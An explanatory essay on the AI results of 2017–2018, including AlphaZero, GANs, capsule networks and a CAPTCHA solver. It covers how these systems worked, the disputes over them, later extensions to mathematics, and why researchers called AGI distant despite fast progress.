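# Rapid AI progress, researchers' caution about AGI, and the fear of an AI winter

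## The question in 2017–2018 and the terms it needs

Between October 2017 and December 2018, AI researchers published a series of results that caught the public's attention. Some of their programs reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against themselves. Others generated sharp portraits of people who do not exist, or read the distorted letters that websites used to tell humans from machines. In the same months, several of the best-known people in the field told reporters that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was still a long way off. AGI means a system that can do, or learn to do, the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Some researchers also warned that inflated expectations could end in an "AI winter", a lasting fall in funding for AI research and in interest in it. Outsiders could reasonably ask why the people behind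 such fast progress were so cautious, and whether they had the next winter in mind when they spoke.

Demis Hassabis was responsible for some of the progress and also voiced the caution. He co-founded DeepMind, Google's London AI company, which built AlphaZero, the program that learned all three board games. In early December 2018, around the time *Science* published the AlphaZero results, he told VentureBeat at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference in Montreal, that "there's still much further to go."

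Hassabis's reasons were technical. The rules of a board game fix exactly which position follows from each move, so a program can look ahead reliably. The real world is much harder to model, but a system needs some model of it to plan there. People also start with knowledge that the programs lack. Someone playing an unfamiliar Atari game soon sees which shapes to avoid and which to approach, whereas a program first has to learn to make out what is on the screen. He also said that no system of the time could efficiently apply what it had learned in one domain to another.

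Hassabis gave no date, though. VentureBeat's reporter, not Hassabis, wrote that AGI was not around the corner. Hassabis's own words were milder and fit a wide range of estimates. At the same conference, he called AlphaZero "a stepping stone for us all the way to general AI", according to a separate VentureBeat (2018) article. By May 2023 he thought AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" (Fortune, 2023). This may have been a large change of mind, but it is hard to say how large without a number for 2018. He has continued to name unsolved problems. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz (2026), for *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that getting AI to learn continuously "has not been cracked yet".

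### The terms

Definitions of AGI differ. VentureBeat, in the Hassabis interview, defined it as a system that could perform any intellectual task a human can. The definition above is a little wider because it also includes a system that cannot yet do a task but can learn it. An accountant can take up chess, learn some Spanish and plan a house move, and an AGI would need a similar range of abilities. Hassabis expected a human-level system to require, among other things, transfer learning (using in one task what the system learned in another), conceptual knowledge, planning, language and symbolic reasoning. People who agree about what the technology can do can still give very different dates for AGI because they define it differently.

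Narrow AI performs one task or one family of tasks. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whom VentureBeat interviewed for the same article, gave the example of a system that is very good at driving but would be a disaster on a first date. AlphaZero is harder to classify because its learning method was more general than any program it produced. The method worked for three games, but *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and machine learning, points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

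A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a "weight", and passes on a result. To recognise a handwritten digit, a network might take the brightness of each pixel in a 28-by-28 image as input and produce a score for each of the ten digits. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) described a network for this job with 8.2 million adjustable numbers.

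In deep learning, researchers set those numbers by training networks of many layers on data, not by hand. A procedure compares the network's output with the desired one, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly, repeating this many times. Most of the famous results of these years came from deep learning, but Computer Vision News (2018) noted that the program that read the distorted letters did not use it.

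Reinforcement learning is a way to train a program when nobody can supply the right answer for each step. The program acts, receives a reward, and adjusts itself to earn more reward later. AlphaZero received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It played against a copy of itself, which researchers call self-play. Hinton complained to VentureBeat that such reward signals are "wimpy" because a single number, arriving rarely, has to guide changes to millions of weights.

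A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. The digit images come from a benchmark called MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. A system's score is the share of test images it gets wrong.

Hype means claims or expectations that run ahead of the evidence. Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, gave an example on a 1984 conference panel, which McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985). A property developer wanted to build an industrial park only for companies that made expert systems, programs that apply knowledge collected from human specialists. He believed that such a program held everything a person knew and behaved just like that person. Schank told him that nobody knew how to do that yet. "No, but that's what expert systems are," the developer replied. In this case a would-be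 investor held the inflated expectation, and the researcher tried to correct it. Sellers can also inflate expectations. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, described Hassabis as quick to criticise people who hype AI for business reasons.

On the same panel, Drew McDermott, also of Yale, gave an early description of an AI winter. In his worst case, the big government programmes fail, every startup goes under, large companies lose interest, and a backlash cuts off the money, so researchers rename their projects to hide the connection with AI. He said some people already called this the "AI Winter", but he did not think it likely. Histories of the field usually count two winters, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s, though at least one historian disputes the first. A fall in the share prices of AI companies is not a winter by itself, since research money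 and interest may hold up.

### The results, October 2017 to December 2018

- 18 October 2017: DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which after three days of self-play beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0, as Silver and Hassabis (2017) reported in *AlphaGo Zero*.
- 26 October 2017: Vicarious, a Californian company, published its solver for text CAPTCHAs (the distorted-letter tests) in *Science*, as WGBH (2017) reported that day; The World (2017) put its accuracy on the reCAPTCHA version at 67 percent.
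- October 2017: Sabour and colleagues reported an error rate of 0.25 percent on MNIST with a new design, the capsule network.
- October 2017: Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017), in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, presented generated portraits of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.
- 5 December 2017: Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced AlphaZero, which lost none of its 100 games against the chess program Stockfish.
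- Summer 2018: OpenAI Five, a program from the research company OpenAI, beat a five-person team that included four professionals at the video game Dota 2, according to VentureBeat.
- November 2018: Google released BERT, a language system from which, VentureBeat wrote, developers could train a strong program of their own in 30 minutes on Google's specialised hardware.
- By early December 2018: DeepMind's AlphaFold had taken first place among 98 entrants in CASP13, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, as VentureBeat reported.
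- 6 December 2018: *Science* published the full, peer-reviewed AlphaZero results, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) summarised in *AlphaZero*: 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games against Stockfish.

The method behind the portraits goes back to *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks. One produces images, the other distinguishes them from real ones, and training improves both. For three years the images remained modest. Karras and colleagues wrote that GANs gave sharp images "only in fairly small resolutions". Their own large portraits, and others that followed, made the method striking to people outside the field.

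### Four claims in one question

Anyone who suspects that researchers played down AGI in 2018 because they feared a winter is putting together four claims:

1. AI progress was fast.
2. Fast progress means that AGI is near.
3. Researchers said that AGI was far off.
4. They said so to prevent a collapse of funding.

The claims support each other. If progress was fast, and fast progress means AGI is near, then AGI was near in 2018. It would then be odd that the experts denied it, and a hidden motive would explain why they did. But if fast progress does not mean AGI is near, researchers may have called AGI distant because they believed it was. They may also have feared an AI winter, but that fear is not needed to explain what they said.

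Silver and Hassabis wrote of "rapid progress in a wide variety of domains", and Scientific American wrote, when the full AlphaZero results appeared, that AI had "barreled ahead". A score of 100 games to 0 supports that view. But several results published close together can make progress look faster than it was. Scott Phoenix, a co-founder of Vicarious, told The World that his team had developed its CAPTCHA technique several years earlier and held it back until technology companies could update their tests. On MNIST, as Sabour and colleagues acknowledged, another team had already reached an error rate of 0.21 percent in 2013 by combining several networks and training on rotated and rescaled copies of the images. Sabour and colleagues used a single network and altered the training images only by shifting them up to two pixels, so their result was an advance in some respects, though not in the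 error rate. A reader could reasonably call progress spectacular in Go and slow in reading digits, but neither judgment would show how far away AGI was.

The inference from fast progress to nearby AGI is a general rule about evidence, and whether it is sound doesn't depend on how much progress was made in 2017–2018. Estimating when AGI will arrive requires knowing both how fast the field is moving and how far it has to go. People disagree about how far, because they disagree about which abilities are missing and whether better game-playing brings them any closer. Hassabis accepted the progress and still thought that transfer and planning in the real world lay well ahead. Someone else might have thought that the remaining distance was short, or that progress would soon become much faster.

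What researchers said and believed about AGI is a separate question from whether they were right. Hassabis would still have said in 2018 that there was much further to go even if AGI had arrived in 2019. AGI could also be centuries away without most researchers having thought so. Two interviews cannot establish what a whole field believed, and surveys that ask many researchers when they expect AGI are better evidence. Hassabis and Hinton also did not say quite the same thing. Hinton objected partly to the picture that the term "AGI" calls up, of a single robot that is suddenly smarter than everyone; he expected AI systems to take over more and more routine tasks instead.

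As worded, the claim about motive is less independent than the others, because it assumes that researchers called AGI distant. A looser version, that fear of a funding collapse shaped how researchers talked in public, does not need that assumption. McDermott's opening remarks in 1984 are a clear example. He wanted the field to prevent a winter "by disciplining ourselves and educating the public", and he made no forecast about AGI. The worry was still familiar 35 years later, when the blog post *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"* (2019) presented the panel's remarks as a description of "the feelings of many an AI researcher today".

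That is evidence that the fear existed, but not that it produced any particular statement about AGI. A researcher who worries about her grants may also be right that AGI is far away, and she may say so for both reasons. Hassabis gave VentureBeat only technical reasons. He didn't mention funding, but that proves little, since people seldom announce that they are managing expectations. Whatever his motives, anyone can judge his technical reasons on their merits.

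## How AlphaZero worked and how general it was

Hassabis's main technical reason for caution was that board games, unlike the real world, have exact rules. The strength of this argument depends on how AlphaZero used those rules.

Most of AlphaZero's method came from AlphaGo Zero, the Go program of October 2017. The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions, and its training started with games by human experts. For AlphaGo Zero, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues merged the two networks into one and trained it without human games, as they describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. AlphaZero applied this method to chess and shogi with few changes.

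### From a position to a move

The network receives a board position as a stack of grids. In chess, each grid has 8 by 8 squares and records one kind of fact, such as where one player's knights stand. The 119 grids cover the last eight positions plus details like castling rights. The network computes a probability for each possible move and a value between −1 and +1, which estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. The weights start random, so at first both outputs are useless.

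Before choosing a move, the program looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a selection of the possible continuations, rather than simply playing the most probable move. In each "simulation" it follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the program includes the result in the average for every move along the line. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move during training.

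The program needs a rule for choosing which line to follow. For every move $a$ in a position $s$, it keeps the network's probability $P(s,a)$, the number of simulations that have gone through the move, $N(s,a)$, and the average value of those simulations, $Q(s,a)$. At each step it follows the move with the highest $Q(s,a)+U(s,a)$, where

$$U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

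The sum counts the simulations through all the moves in that position, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is a constant that sets how much the program explores. $Q$ favours moves that have turned out well so far. $U$ favours moves with a high probability but few visits, and it shrinks as a move's visits add up, so results eventually outweigh the network's initial estimate.

Here is an invented example. A position has only two legal moves, $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 1, and the program has already run 100 simulations.

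| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Network's probability $P$ | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Visits $N$ | 80 | 20 |
| Average value $Q$ | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Exploration term $U$ | 0.074 | 0.190 |
| $Q+U$ | 0.374 | 0.390 |

A has the better average, but the next simulation goes to B because B has had so few visits. If that simulation ends in a position worth −0.20 to the player choosing between A and B, B's average falls to 0.181 and its total to 0.364, so the following simulation goes to A. If the position is worth +0.90 instead, B's total rises to 0.416 and the program continues examining B.

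After the simulations, the program chooses a move by visit count. If 640 of the 800 simulations went through move A and 160 through move B, the search probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. In training, the program picks a move at random with those probabilities, which keeps the games varied, but in a match it plays A, the most visited move.

### From games to a better network

For each position in a self-play game, the program stores the search probabilities $\pi$ and, once the game is over, the result $z$ (+1, 0 or −1). Training then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce a "loss", a single number that measures how far the outputs were off:

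$$l=(z-v)^2-\pi^{\top}\log p+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result $v$. The second grows as the network's move probabilities $p$ get further from the search probabilities. The last keeps the weights small, so the network is less likely to memorise chance details of particular games.

In the example, the network gave A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If it also predicted a result of 0.10 and the player went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.10)², or 0.81, and the second is about 0.59. A network that matched the search exactly would lower the second term to 0.50, its minimum, which is above zero because the search divided its visits between two moves.

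This works only because the search usually finds better moves than the network does alone. Training brings the network's choices closer to those of the search, and the improved network makes the next search stronger. Silver and colleagues measured how much the search contributed to AlphaGo Zero's play after 40 days of training. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75 percent of games. The same network without lookahead was rated 3,055, a little below the 2015 version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui.

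The researchers also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned through self-play, became the stronger player within its first 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero mastered "ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although human beginners learn about them early.

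### Training time, hardware and results

The figures below come from *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues published in *Science* a year after their preprint.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| First overtook | Stockfish, after 4 hours | Elmo, after 2 hours | the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, after 30 hours |
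| Opponent in the main match | Stockfish, 2016 computer champion | Elmo, 2017 computer champion | AlphaGo Zero |
| Result | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | won 91.2% of games | won 61% of games |

The training times were short largely because of the hardware. DeepMind generated the self-play games on 5,000 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. Nine hours on 5,000 chips is 45,000 chip-hours, or about five years on a single chip. In the chess run described in the preprint, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself.

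During a match, however, AlphaZero examined only about 60,000 positions per second, against Stockfish's 60 million. Stockfish used the search method that had dominated computer chess for decades, which assumes that each side will choose its best reply. It scored positions with a formula that people had designed and tuned. In the preprint, Silver and colleagues suggested that AlphaZero could examine fewer positions because it averages over many evaluations, so that errors tend to cancel out, whereas a search for best replies carries the largest scoring errors back to the move being considered.

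### The dispute over the Stockfish match

The 2017 preprint reported that AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish and drew 72. Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess* collected reactions from eight grandmasters who were playing in London that week. Most were amazed, but Hikaru Nakamura gave the result little credit because, as he understood it, AlphaZero ran on a Google supercomputer and Stockfish on the equivalent of his laptop. This was too harsh, because AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs for training but played the match on one machine with four TPUs, while Stockfish had 64 processor threads.

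Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, had better objections. Each program had exactly one minute per move, but Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it recognise critical moments and spend extra time on them. The version of Stockfish used was a year old. It ran on more threads than anyone had properly tested, and its hash table, which stores positions it has already analysed, was far too small for that many threads. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. He also called the "4 hours" of learning "highly misleading", given the hardware used.

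DeepMind addressed most of this in the *Science* paper. In the new match of 1,000 games, each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move and could divide its time as it liked. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the computer championship it had won. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, its hash table was 32 GiB, up from 1 GB. The main opponent was still the 2016 champion version, but AlphaZero also won additional matches against a development version from January 2018 and against a Stockfish with a strong opening book.

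Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72 percent of games in the first match to 84 percent in the second. AlphaZero's share of the points fell from 64 percent to about 57. The first match had probably exaggerated its lead, though slower games tend to produce more draws anyway. AlphaZero was still the stronger player, and McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, called the new evidence of its superiority conclusive. He singled out the games in which DeepMind cut AlphaZero's thinking time. It still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time but lost with a thirtieth.

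Those games also help address the hardware complaint, which no match could remove entirely because Stockfish could not run on TPUs. To explain the result, any unfair advantage from AlphaZero's chips would have to be equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in thinking time, so little of the dispute over playing strength remains.

### What AlphaZero needed to be given

AlphaZero can be called general because DeepMind used the same algorithm and network design for Go, chess and shogi. It also kept the same settings, except for the learning-rate schedule and the amount of random exploration. It was not obvious that this would work. The network design suited Go, where a pattern of stones means much the same anywhere on the board, but it was a less natural fit for chess, where pawns move in only one direction and a queen can cross the board in a single move. Earlier chess and shogi programs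 had relied on large amounts of specialised knowledge. *Learning to Play* describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-playing system could be both general and strong.

DeepMind still had to train a separate network for each game, starting from random weights. A person who knows chess, by contrast, can begin shogi with some idea of what a piece, a threat or a sacrifice is.

AlphaZero also had perfect knowledge of the rules. Besides avoiding illegal moves, it used them in every simulation to work out which position a move would lead to, whether the game was over and who had won. This search requires an exact simulator, and AlphaGo Zero was about 2,100 Elo points weaker without its search. Training also depended on the rules, which gave a definite result for each of those millions of games. Someone negotiating a contract has no exact simulator of the other side and no undisputed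 score at the end.

Silver and colleagues listed the knowledge that they had supplied, and wrote in the AlphaGo Zero paper that the approach applied most directly to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both players can see everything. In *Science* they claimed a step towards a system that could learn to master any game, which is an ambitious claim but one limited to games.

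### MuZero and planning without the rules

DeepMind soon relaxed one of these requirements. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which searches much as AlphaZero does but learns a model instead of being given the rules of the game.

MuZero first turns what it observes, such as a Go board or an Atari screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. To look ahead, a second part of the network takes a hidden state and a possible move and computes the next hidden state and the immediate reward. A third part gives move probabilities and a value, as in AlphaZero. Training improves the model's predictions of rewards, moves and values. The hidden state doesn't have to represent the board correctly, so the model can leave out whatever doesn't matter for choosing a move.

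By 2019, MuZero had made the AlphaZero approach work without a hand-written simulator. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set a record on a benchmark of 57 Atari video games, beating the previous best system in 42 of them. Until then, programs that planned ahead had done poorly on Atari, and the best Atari methods had done poorly at games like chess.

But the learned model worked less well in messier environments. In Go, MuZero benefited from searches far longer than those it had trained with. In Atari, extra search helped only a little and stopped helping at around 100 simulations, which Schrittwieser and colleagues thought might be due to errors in the model. MuZero also still had to play the real game a great deal to learn. Even a version designed to need less experience used 200 million frames per Atari game, about 39 days of non-stop play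 at 60 frames a second. All of these games also had a score, and Schrittwieser and colleagues noted that their method did not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

Self-play left a surprising weakness even in Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs (2022)* describes an attack on KataGo, a superhuman open-source program that learned by self-play, much like AlphaZero. The researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo. The opponent learned to steer KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

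The attack worked even when KataGo searched more deeply, running ten million simulations per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to carry it out without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developers then added positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust? (2024)* found that this helped, but not enough. A retrained attacker won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. KataGo then went through another round of defensive training, but a new attacker won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version, which was running 65,536 simulations per move. A human could easily have played the positions involved correctly.

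A likely explanation is that a program trained by self-play learns only from positions that its own copies reach against each other, and those copies rarely built such rings. If so, the weakness comes from the training method. The experiments involved KataGo and other programs, not AlphaZero, so they don't prove that AlphaZero had the same flaw. But they make it risky to infer from a very high rating that a program understands the game as a strong human does, only better. KataGo had a superhuman rating despite its flaw, because ratings reflect results against ordinary opponents.

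### From games to proofs

The most ambitious extension of AlphaZero has been to mathematics. A proof has no opponent, but a formal language can supply the exact rules and the clear score. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each proof, so a system can make millions of attempts and learn from those that succeed.

Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof as a pre-trained language model coupled with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, it worked alongside AlphaGeometry, a separate system for geometry. Nature Asia (2025) reported that the two solved four of the six problems. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. In November 2025, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues published the full account, *Olympiad-level formal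 mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, which described AlphaProof as "AlphaZero-inspired".

A game program can make its own training data by playing, but AlphaProof needed a huge supply of problems, so DeepMind obtained about 80 million by automatically translating mathematical statements into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics (2026)* explains that for a hard problem, AlphaProof also generates variants and trains on those before returning to the original. AlphaProof is more general than AlphaZero in that one system can attempt many kinds of problem. It still depends on having its answers checked with perfect reliability, which is possible in mathematics but not in most other work.

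Like AlphaProof, Harmonic's Aristotle system combines a language model with tree search in Lean. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification (2026)* credits it with a gold-medal performance at the 2025 Olympiad. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research (2026)*, an experimental general-purpose model from OpenAI reached a gold-medal score on the same problems while writing its proofs in ordinary language rather than Lean. Former medallists graded its proofs and gave it 35 out of 42. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score, which the Olympiad certified.

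Researchers have since turned to the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In January 2026 Aristotle produced a Lean proof of problem 728 from an argument by GPT-5.2 Pro, a general-purpose language model. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728 (2026)* calls it the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution in the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* counts the problem as open, but minor and within reach of known methods. Problem 397, also solved that month, turned out to have been a question in a 2012 Chinese team-selection test.

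Counts of such successes should be interpreted carefully for the same reason. *From Solvers to Research (2026)* discusses a project that screened 700 conjectures labelled "open" and reported 13 successes. Some of the 13 were existing answers that the system had found in the literature, and nobody had independently checked that all 700 were really open.

DeepMind has continued its own line of systems with AlphaProof Nexus. *Quo Vadis? (2026)* reports that it solved several open Erdős problems autonomously, though no peer-reviewed journal had yet published the solutions. A separate, general-purpose system settled a prominent and long-standing open problem with a construction that experts had missed, and a group of mathematicians including Noga Alon and Tim Gowers then checked and simplified the proof. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists (2026)* treats this result as different in kind from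 Olympiad success.

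## GANs, capsule networks and the CAPTCHA solver

AlphaZero could learn by playing against itself because the rules of chess determine who has won. Nobody has written comparably exact rules for what makes a picture look like a real face, or which squiggles count as a letter A. The three image results of October 2017 used different substitutes for such rules. In a GAN, a second network learns to judge the images. Capsule networks and Vicarious's CAPTCHA solver relied on built-in assumptions about how parts fit together into objects.

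### The contest inside a GAN

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police. The generator, $G$, turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. The discriminator, $D$, takes an image and outputs the probability that it is real, meaning that it comes from the training collection and not from the generator. One formula governs the training of both:

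$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, over real images $x$ in the first term and over random inputs $z$ in the second. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise $V$ and the generator to lower it. Suppose the discriminator gives real images a probability of 0.9 and generated ones 0.1. Each term is then log 0.9, and $V$ is about −0.21. If the generator improves until the discriminator can only guess and gives every image 0.5, $V$ falls to −log 4, or about −1.39.

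Training alternates between the two networks:

1. Take a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, and adjust the discriminator so that it separates them better.
2. Generate a new batch, and adjust the generator so that the discriminator rates its images as more likely to be real.
3. Repeat.

The generator never receives a real image. It learns only from how the discriminator's output would change if the generated pixels were slightly different.

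Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the contest has the right end point. For any given generator, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ and $p_g(x)$ are the probabilities of image $x$ among real and generated images. If some kind of face is three times as common in the real collection as in the generator's output, this discriminator gives it 0.75, and training pushes the generator to produce more such faces. Against the best discriminator, the generator can bring $V$ down to −log 4 and no further, and it gets there only by matching the real distribution exactly.

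But the proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum before each change to the generator, and real training meets neither condition.

### Why training goes wrong

Early in training, the generated images are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. The term $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ then hardly changes when an image gets slightly better, so the generator has almost nothing to learn from. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested training the generator to raise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has the same end point. When the discriminator gives a generated image a 0.01 probability of being real, this makes the learning signal about 99 times as strong, measured at the raw score that the discriminator converts into a probability.

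The generator's output can also lose variety. If the generator trains for too long against an unchanging discriminator, it may produce only the few images that the discriminator rates most highly, turning many different values of $z$ into the same picture. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "the Helvetica scenario", and researchers now usually call it mode collapse. Karras and colleagues pointed out that the GAN method doesn't explicitly require the generator to cover everything in the training data, and that collapses tend to happen over the course of a dozen or so training batches. Typically the discriminator overshoots, its corrections become exaggerated, and the numbers inside both networks escalate.

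One test measures the loss of variety by having the generator draw three handwritten digits at once, one in each colour channel, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. A separate classifier counts how many of them appear in 25,600 images. A good modern GAN covers all 1,000 easily, so the test uses deliberately weak networks. Karras and colleagues reported that, with the weakest discriminator, a GAN with the original objective produced about 31 combinations on average, while their own method produced about 860.

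### Growing the networks

Large images make these problems worse. Their extra detail makes it easier to tell generated images from real ones, and when the two are too easy to tell apart, the corrections that reach the generator can point in more or less random directions. Large images also take up more memory, so each training step must use fewer of them. When Karras and colleagues cut the batch from 64 images to 16 in one experiment, their measure of the gap between real and generated faces grew more than tenfold.

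They dealt with this by starting both networks on images of 4 by 4 pixels, which show little of a face beyond light and dark areas. Once the discriminator has seen 800,000 real images, new layers double the resolution to 8 by 8. The new layers have no influence at first, and their weight rises gradually over the next 800,000 images so that they don't disrupt what the networks have already learned. Training continues at that size for another 800,000 images before the next doubling. After eight doublings, the images measure 1,024 by 1,024. The older layers keep training throughout, but they have mostly learned the large-scale structure by the time new layers are added, so the new ones only need to add detail.

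This also saved a lot of time, because small images are quick to process. On a single graphics processor, the growing networks processed 6.4 million images in 96 hours. Karras and colleagues estimated that full-size networks would have needed about 520 hours. Training the networks that produced the final portraits took four days on eight processors.

To keep the generated images varied, they added a simple statistic to the discriminator that measures how much the images in a batch differ from one another. If generated batches are more alike than real ones, the discriminator can use this statistic to reject them, so the generator has to produce more varied images.

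The improvement was hard to measure. Goodfellow and colleagues had admitted in 2014 that their own score was unreliable for large images. Karras and colleagues proposed comparing small patches of real and generated images at several scales, with a lower score for a closer match. On faces of 128 by 128 pixels, progressive growing alone reduced the average score from 9.28 to 4.28, and the complete method with longer training reduced it to 2.96. An established measure of variety barely changed, from 0.285 to 0.283, although the pictures were visibly better, because it compares generated images with each other, not with real ones.

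They also reported two scores that other groups used. The "inception score" is higher when a separate recognition network assigns each generated image to one category with high probability and the images are spread over many categories. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten categories, the best run scored 8.80, against a previous record of 7.90 for systems trained without category labels. The average over ten runs was 8.56. Karras and colleagues considered the average much more meaningful because "one can be lucky with individual runs (as we were)". For the large portraits they reported a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 7.30. FID compares the features a recognition network extracts from generated and real images, and lower is better.

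The quality of the portraits also depended a good deal on careful data preparation. The team started with 202,599 photographs of celebrities, cleaned them with two other neural networks, aligned each one by the eyes and mouth, and kept the best 30,000. For other subjects, such as bedrooms, they trained a separate network for each of 30 categories, at only 256 by 256 pixels. They wrote that there was "a long way to true photorealism" and that the networks did not reliably follow constraints, such as keeping certain objects straight. But they thought convincing realism might be within reach for faces.

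### Diffusion models take over

Diffusion models, which Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, showed that the contest between two networks wasn't necessary, since they have no discriminator. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Topology Optimization* (2022) describes how they work. A fixed procedure repeatedly adds a little noise to a training image until only noise is left, and a network learns to reverse it. Each step multiplies the image by $\sqrt{\alpha}$ and adds random noise with variance $1-\alpha$. If $\alpha$ were 0.99 at every step, the original image's contribution would shrink to less than 1 percent after a thousand steps. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. Because the noising procedure is fixed, developers don't have to keep two networks in balance.

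In 2021 diffusion models overtook GANs on a standard test. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) reported an FID of 2.97 at 128 by 128 pixels and 7.72 at 512 by 512 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The 7.72 is not comparable with the 7.30 for the celebrity portraits, because ImageNet has a far wider range of subjects. Their models also covered more of the variety in the training data, where GANs had long been weak. Researchers soon applied diffusion to image editing and to producing pictures from written descriptions.

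GANs kept one clear advantage in efficiency. A GAN produces an image in a single pass through its generator, while Dhariwal and Nichol's diffusion model needed at least 25 passes to match BigGAN-deep, a strong GAN of the time. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023) compared a later diffusion model with StyleGAN-XL and found similar quality, but the diffusion model had 675 million parameters against 166 million, and diffusion models usually took longer to produce an image. So researchers probably moved to diffusion for its simpler training and better coverage as well as its picture quality.

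### What capsules were meant to fix

Capsule networks grew out of a criticism of convolutional networks, the standard tool for recognising images. A convolutional network applies the same small feature detectors at every position, so it can find an edge or a loop anywhere in an image. Many then use "max-pooling", which keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood. This makes the network less sensitive to small shifts, but it discards the exact position of each feature. Losing that information can matter because a loop with a tail may be a 6 or a 9, depending on where the tail joins.

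Sabour and colleagues also objected to how these networks handle changes of viewpoint. Repeating the detectors across the image handles position, but not rotation, size or skew. A designer could add copies for those too, but the number needed multiplies with each property. Ten settings for each of three properties require 1,000 copies of a detector, and a fourth property raises that to 10,000. The alternative is a labelled training set that grows just as quickly.

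A capsule is a small group of units whose outputs form a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. The arrow's length represents the probability that a certain thing, such as a 7, is present. Its direction represents the thing's properties, such as its slant or the thickness of its strokes. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the network "squashes" each capsule's total input $\mathbf{s}_j$ into an output $\mathbf{v}_j$:

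$$\mathbf{v}_j=\frac{\lVert\mathbf{s}_j\rVert^2}{1+\lVert\mathbf{s}_j\rVert^2}\,\frac{\mathbf{s}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{s}_j\rVert}$$

The first fraction sets the output's length, and the second preserves the input's direction. An input of length 0.1 is shortened to about 0.01, one of length 1 to 0.5, and one of length 10 to 0.99.

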